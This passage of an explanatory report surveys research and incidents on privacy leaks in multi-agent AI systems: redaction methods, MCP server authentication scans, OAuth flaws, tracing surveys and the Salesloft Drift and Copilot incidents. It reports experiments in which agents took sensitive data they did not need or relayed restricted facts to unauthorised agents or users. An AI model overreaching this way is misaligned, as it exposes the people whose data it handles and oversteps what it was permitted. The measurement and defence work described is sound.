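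Attaching to each fact a list of the audiences allowed to receive it worked better. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked in none of 48 outputs and Qwen leaked in four. When 5% of the audience labels were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in two outputs and DeepSeek in three. When 30% were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 and DeepSeek in 15. Reversing the meaning of the lists produced nearly as many leaks as giving no warning.

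The researchers wrote the lists from the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that software could extract them from a real conversation. The lists also did no better than a clear sentence stating the restriction, which produced at most one leak in 48 for each model. Their practical advantage is that ordinary code can read them, so a gateway could remove the forbidden facts before the next agent received them. In the experiment, the agent still received those facts and had to obey the list.

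### Redacting according to the recipient

Redacting every sensitive value also hides it from agents that are allowed to have it. Dana's billing agent may need Marta's account number, while the translation agent doesn't. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) presents RECONS, a system that detects sensitive values and checks whether the receiving agent may have them. If not, it replaces, rewrites or removes them.

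The main test used 405 scenarios, each with six arrangements of two to ten agents. Protected values appeared 34,884 times in messages, tool calls, shared memory, logs and other places. "Remaining leakage" is the share of unauthorized appearances that were still readable after redaction.

| Method | Remaining leakage | Authorized information kept |
|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
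| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS leaked about as much as blanket redaction but kept far more of the information that agents were entitled to. However, only 303 of the 34,884 appearances were authorized, and they came from ten scenarios. With no redaction, every authorized value should have remained available, yet the table's first row gives 0.0%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

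The recipient check may have contributed little to RECONS's results. A simpler version replaced it with a fixed list of the fields agents could share in each scenario, regardless of who would receive them. This version kept all the authorized information and leaked 29.81%, only about half a percentage point more than the full system. Most of the improvement over blanket redaction therefore came from knowing which fields each scenario permitted. However, in a separate test of 2,092 detected values that the receiving agent shouldn't have had, the recipient check blocked them all, while the list let 50 through.

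Detecting sensitive values was a much bigger problem than deciding whether to share them. Of the 10,116 leaks that remained under RECONS, 95.5% involved values that the system had never detected. The other 4.5% occurred where it couldn't identify a recipient. Leakage was 17.6% for values such as names and addresses, but 55.7% for values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies.

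The detector also performed poorly on structured data. In development tests, it found 85% of identifiers, account numbers and similar values in messages between agents, but only 39% of those in tool-call arguments. A gateway that removes fields by name would avoid this problem.

### Four different meanings of "leak"

Suppose Dana's assistant requests Marta's whole record, includes her identity number in a note to the translation agent, and leaves the number out of the final summary. *PrivacyPeek* would count one failure, because the assistant received the number without needing it. *EAIR* would count none, because nothing restricted reached Dana. *Facts Without Rules* would record that the note contained the number but wouldn't count a leak in the final summary. Ogundoyin and Ikram would count every place where an unauthorized agent could read the number, so it could count twice if it appeared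 in both a message and shared memory.

The figures of 52.0%, 77.8% and 29.25% therefore can't be used to rank the systems. The studies also differ on how often unneeded data ends up in the answer. The assistant in *EAIR* relayed 70 of 73 disclosures, while most of the excess data in *PrivacyPeek* never appeared in the agent's reply. This is probably because the restricted fields in *EAIR* were relevant to the employee's question, whereas a home address, for example, is irrelevant to a report on blood sugar.

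The results are more consistent on remedies. Instructions to the model reduced excess requests in *PrivacyPeek* but still left many leaks in *Facts Without Rules*. Explicit permissions worked much better, whether they were attached to a request, as in *EAIR*, or to each fact, as in Wang and colleagues' lists. But in both experiments the researchers supplied permissions they knew to be correct, while a company would have to work them out and keep them up to date.

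### Tests designed to find failures

All four studies put protected information within the agents' reach and then measured what happened to it. In every *PrivacyPeek* task, the agent can access sensitive data it doesn't need. The 77.8% in *EAIR* comes from a configuration that the paper describes as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues deliberately removed warnings and imposed a 25-word limit to put pressure on the summaries. Ogundoyin and Ikram gave the agents they added to a scenario no permission to receive the protected values, so any disclosure to those agents was a violation.

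These choices make it easier to find failures and compare remedies, but the resulting rates don't apply to ordinary work. If one in 20 of Dana's requests gave her assistant a chance to take data it didn't need, and it took half of those chances, it would overreach in 2.5% of all requests. None of the studies measured how common such chances are.

The software that coordinates the agents can also affect the leak rate. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios with the same model on eight agent frameworks, each with its own way of passing work between agents. The share of recorded events that leaked a protected value ranged from 0.29% on Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.38% on AutoGen.

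## What measurements, surveys and incidents show

To find out how often real systems leave data within an agent's reach, somebody has to examine the systems that organisations run, since experiments designed to find failures can't show this. MCP servers are the easiest to examine because anyone can find the ones on the public internet and request a list of their tools.

### Counting servers on the public internet

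Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for text that MCP servers typically send. They found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 responded as working MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found one mistake.

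| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Any program that can reach an open server can list and call its tools. The MCP specification allows this by making authorization optional. An open server receives no token, so it can't apply a rule about Dana or her assistant, and its log can't be used to identify either of them reliably. A fixed key has the same weakness if several people share it.

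*Exposed by Design* (2026), a smaller audit, found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. These include servers that use fixed tokens or API keys, so 91.8% is not the share with no authentication. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues' count is 69.55%. *Exposed by Design* also found fixed tokens that were empty or easy to predict, so some servers that appear protected are effectively open.

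### What an open server exposes

Open servers don't necessarily hold private data. A tool that converts currencies or searches public documentation, for example, has little need to identify its users. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to contain sensitive data.

In one very different case, a company had connected an MCP server to its customer records for internal use and had mistakenly left out authentication. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the fault to the company, and it is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510. They don't report that anyone stole the records. They also don't say how many servers they examined, so nobody can calculate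 from this case how many of the 3,233 expose private data.

A server that stores no records can also be dangerous. *Exposed by Design* drew its sample from a pool of 640 servers, and in that pool it counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating system commands without authentication. Such a tool could expose whatever else is on the machine.

The count of 7,973 leaves out servers on users' own machines, on private networks, behind firewalls or behind services that hide their addresses. Dana's company would probably keep its support server on a private network, where this method couldn't find it. The count may also include one service several times, because the researchers removed duplicates only by address and port. When they later examined 1,118 of the servers closely, they discarded 387 as repeats. The 40.55% is therefore a share of addresses, and the share of services or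 companies could be quite different.

The figure may also go out of date quickly. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that the official registry of MCP servers grew from 16,548 to 24,135 entries in 39 days last summer. Of the August entries, 13,228 offered a remote version. Afsar also cites the audit of 414 servers, which found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Registry entries and working servers are different populations, as Wei and Xiong caution, so dividing 7,973 by a registry total wouldn't give the share that Zhou and colleagues found.

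### Flaws in 119 servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers implement OAuth. They limited the test to servers with dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with the authorization server without an administrator's help. This is convenient for MCP because a server's owner can't know in advance which applications people will use. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic client registration.

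Only 119 of those remained after the researchers removed repeats, servers that didn't work and others they couldn't test. Every one of the 119 had at least one flaw. These were the most common:

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets an unknown program register any return address | 114 |
| Doesn't properly enforce a check that protects stolen sign-in codes | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user where the result of the sign-in will go | 72 |
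| Accepts a return address that it should reject | 28 |

The return address is where the authorization server sends the code that a program exchanges for a token. An attacker who controls that address may receive Dana's code, but only if she opens a misleading link and approves the request. The resulting token would be genuine and would name Dana, so the support system would probably accept it.

The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335. The researchers discarded 54 false alarms raised by their software and confirmed each remaining flaw by hand, stopping before they accessed anyone's real data. Nine of the flaws they reported during the study, including the one that exposed customer records, now have public catalogue entries.

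"Every server" here covers only MCP servers with OAuth that let programs register themselves, and the most common flaw was in that registration process. The researchers also left out 316 servers that they couldn't test because of strict company access controls, and those may well have been better protected. The result is good evidence that self-registration is often unsafe, but weak evidence about a company that approves each application by hand.

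### How few tools declare their output

Authentication can identify Dana's assistant, but a gateway can remove a field by name only if it knows which fields a tool returns. An MCP tool can declare those fields in an output schema, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) makes optional. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that 234 of 1,856 tools declared one, a count that Millstone and colleagues cite.

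Researchers searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked the results by popularity and selected 100 servers by hand. They connected to each server and collected its tool descriptions. Every tool declared the input it accepts, but only 12.6% declared their output. The sample leaves out servers that generate their tool definitions while running.

The 234 are individual tools, so a few large servers could account for most of them. Afsar tested a random sample of 400 registry servers that run locally, and 195 started and responded. One of these had 300 of the sample's 2,766 tools. Developers also tended to decide on optional information for a whole server at once. On each server with tools, either all of them had safety notes, such as whether a tool can delete data, or none did.

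It is hard to tell whether 12.6% is too high or too low for MCP tools in general. In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of tools lacked safety notes, compared with 41.5% in a set of servers he had picked by hand. This suggests that tools on well-known servers are more likely to have safety notes. But Shi, Fu and colleagues also chose popular projects, and 82.5% of the tools in their sample lacked such notes.

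### What a missing schema means for redaction

A tool without an output schema may still return data that software can parse. *Structured Content vs Content* examined the code of 22 popular servers to see what they return. The servers were chosen to cover different ways of handling results, so the counts below aren't estimates for MCP as a whole.

| What the server sends | Servers | What a gateway could do |
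|---|---|---|
| Text containing JSON, a format with named fields | 8 | Remove fields by name once somebody has worked out the names |
| Prose or other formatted text | 10 | Often only search for patterns |
| Structured data and text | 3 | Redact both |
| Text containing JSON, with a schema in the code that the server never sends | 1 | Use a schema that somebody copies from the code |

In the first case, Dana's company could call the tool a few times, list the fields and write its own schema, which it would have to keep up to date. In the second, the label marking the identity number may be gone before the gateway receives the result, so the company would do better to redact the number in the server or the database.

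Servers that send structured data create a different problem. The MCP specification recommends that they also return the same data as text, so that older software can read it. A result for Marta could then look like this:

```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text",
      "text": "Marta Silva, Business plan, ID 482913067" }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "name": "Marta Silva",
    "plan": "Business",
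    "national_id": "482913067"
  }
}
```

Removing `national_id` from the structured data leaves the number in the text. The specification's example of a user list includes email addresses in both the structured data and the text. A safer gateway would redact the structured data, discard the server's text and write new text from the redacted data.

Redaction can also conflict with the schema. In the specification's example, the schema requires each user's email address, and the specification recommends that the receiving software check results against the schema. If a gateway drops the address, that check will fail, and the host may reject the whole result. The gateway therefore has to change the schema it passes to the host or replace the address with a mask that the schema accepts.

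Even if all 1,856 tools had declared their output, somebody would still have to decide which fields an agent may read.

### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, asked companies whether they could work out afterwards who had asked for a call, which an outside scan of servers can't show. It received 285 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 and published the results as *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* in February 2026. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

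Two sources describe the best-known result differently. Strata Identity reports that 28% of organisations can reliably trace agents' actions to "a human sponsor" across all environments, while the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) gives the same figure for tracing them to "a human or system". A company that can trace a nightly report only as far as the scheduling software would count under the alliance's wording but not under Strata's. The share that can reliably trace actions to a person may therefore be below 28%.

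"Human sponsor" is also ambiguous, because it could mean Dana, who asked for the summary, or Omar, who is accountable for the assistant. A good agent register would identify Omar but wouldn't help anyone find out that Dana made the request. A further 46% of respondents said they could trace actions in some environments, so most of the other 72% reported at least some ability to trace them.

Strata similarly shortens another result, reporting that 44% of organisations authenticate agents with static API keys, when the alliance's figure also includes those that plan to. Both changes make the problem sound a little clearer, and Strata sells products to solve it. That is a reason to use the alliance's wording, though it doesn't make the survey wrong.

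The 28% result would have a margin of error of about five percentage points if the 285 respondents were a random sample, but neither organisation claims they were. Only 40% of respondents' organisations had agents in production, so many of the others were probably describing pilots or plans.

The larger weakness is that respondents assessed their own organisations, and the survey didn't ask them to trace a real action. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half reported both. Some may have become confident because they had found the missing agents, but others were probably overconfident.

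Other evidence is consistent with the 28% figure but doesn't confirm it. In a third survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organizations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's, as one would expect where agents log in as their users. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions, limit them to what somebody had delegated and contest them afterwards.

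Dana's company could measure how often its logs identify the person behind an agent call, which would give it a better answer than opinion does. It could pick 50 calls at random from the past month and ask an investigator to find the person behind each one.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

The exposure of customer records is one of three confirmed incidents from 2025 and 2026 that tested different controls. The largest involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, which many companies use to store customer records and support cases. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

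Salesloft confirmed that attackers had entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report Google's finding that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

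The attackers exported support cases, user records and account records, then searched them for passwords and access keys. Customers and staff sometimes put such secrets in tickets, as Marta did with her identity number.

Salesforce received valid tokens, and the investigators found no fault in its core platform. Salesloft had failed to protect the tokens. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Short-lived access tokens alone wouldn't have stopped the thieves, because they also had refresh tokens.

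The limits on token access also worked, and so did the logging. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but those tokens could reach only accounts that somebody had connected to Drift. The attackers deleted records of their query jobs in Salesforce but didn't affect the logs, so companies could still investigate what had been taken.

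The attackers used the Drift agent's tokens directly and didn't need to trick its language model, so a defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. A gateway that redacted data on its way to the agent wouldn't have helped either if the attackers could call Salesforce without going through it. Limits inside Salesforce on what Drift's tokens could read would still have applied.

### A label that Copilot ignored

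The third incident involved Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search and summarise a user's email. Companies can label messages as confidential and set a policy meant to stop Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot summarised some confidential messages despite such a policy.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, in which the company blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that inboxes were unaffected but that sent messages may contain earlier incoming ones. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that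 Microsoft issued a configuration update to fix the fault.

In this case, people had classified the messages correctly and written the right policy, but the software failed to enforce it for two folders.

These were users' own folders, so most people probably saw summaries only of messages they could already open, which limits the harm. The control still failed, because the policy was meant to keep labelled text from the assistant regardless of who asked.

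| Incident | Control that failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records on an open MCP server | Authentication | Researchers reported it to the company |
| Salesloft Drift | Protection of delegated tokens | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Enforcement of a confidentiality label | Microsoft corrected the software |

None of these incidents began with an injected instruction or involved a missing audit entry. They therefore provide no evidence about how well the defences tested on AgentDojo work in practice or how often logs omit an agent's actions.

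### Successes that nobody counts

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) disputes the conclusion some people drew from the Copilot fault that the assistant leaks confidential information all the time. The objection is reasonable, since reports of failures can't show how often the control succeeds. Nobody writes a news story about a message that was correctly withheld.

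A gateway that lets through ten identity numbers in a year is 100 times more reliable than one that lets through a single number, if the first handled ten million responses containing such a number and the second handled 10,000. Incident reports rarely include the totals needed for this comparison. Incident counts also make companies that don't look very hard for leaks look better, because a company with good logs will find leaks that another would miss.

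Some of the missing information exists but isn't public. When a policy blocks a prompt to Copilot, Microsoft alerts the customer's own security administrators. Microsoft has also announced a standard message telling users when a policy has restricted Copilot's access to content. Neither the alerts nor the message provides a public count of successes. Millstone and colleagues give no results from their production version of OBPE.

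Even a complete count of blocked fields would be hard to interpret. If Dana's gateway removed 40,000 identity numbers last year, it prevented fewer than 40,000 harmful disclosures, because most of those numbers would have entered the model's input and never appeared in an answer. The count would also leave out every number that the gateway failed to recognise.

The company can check its gateway by planting test data. It could create a few invented customers with identity numbers that appear nowhere else, put some of those numbers in ticket text, and regularly ask the assistant to summarise the tickets. It would then search everything sent to the model provider for the planted numbers. If 1,000 independent runs produced no leak, the true leak rate for requests like these would probably be below 0.3%. Testing other tools and ways of writing the number would require more runs.
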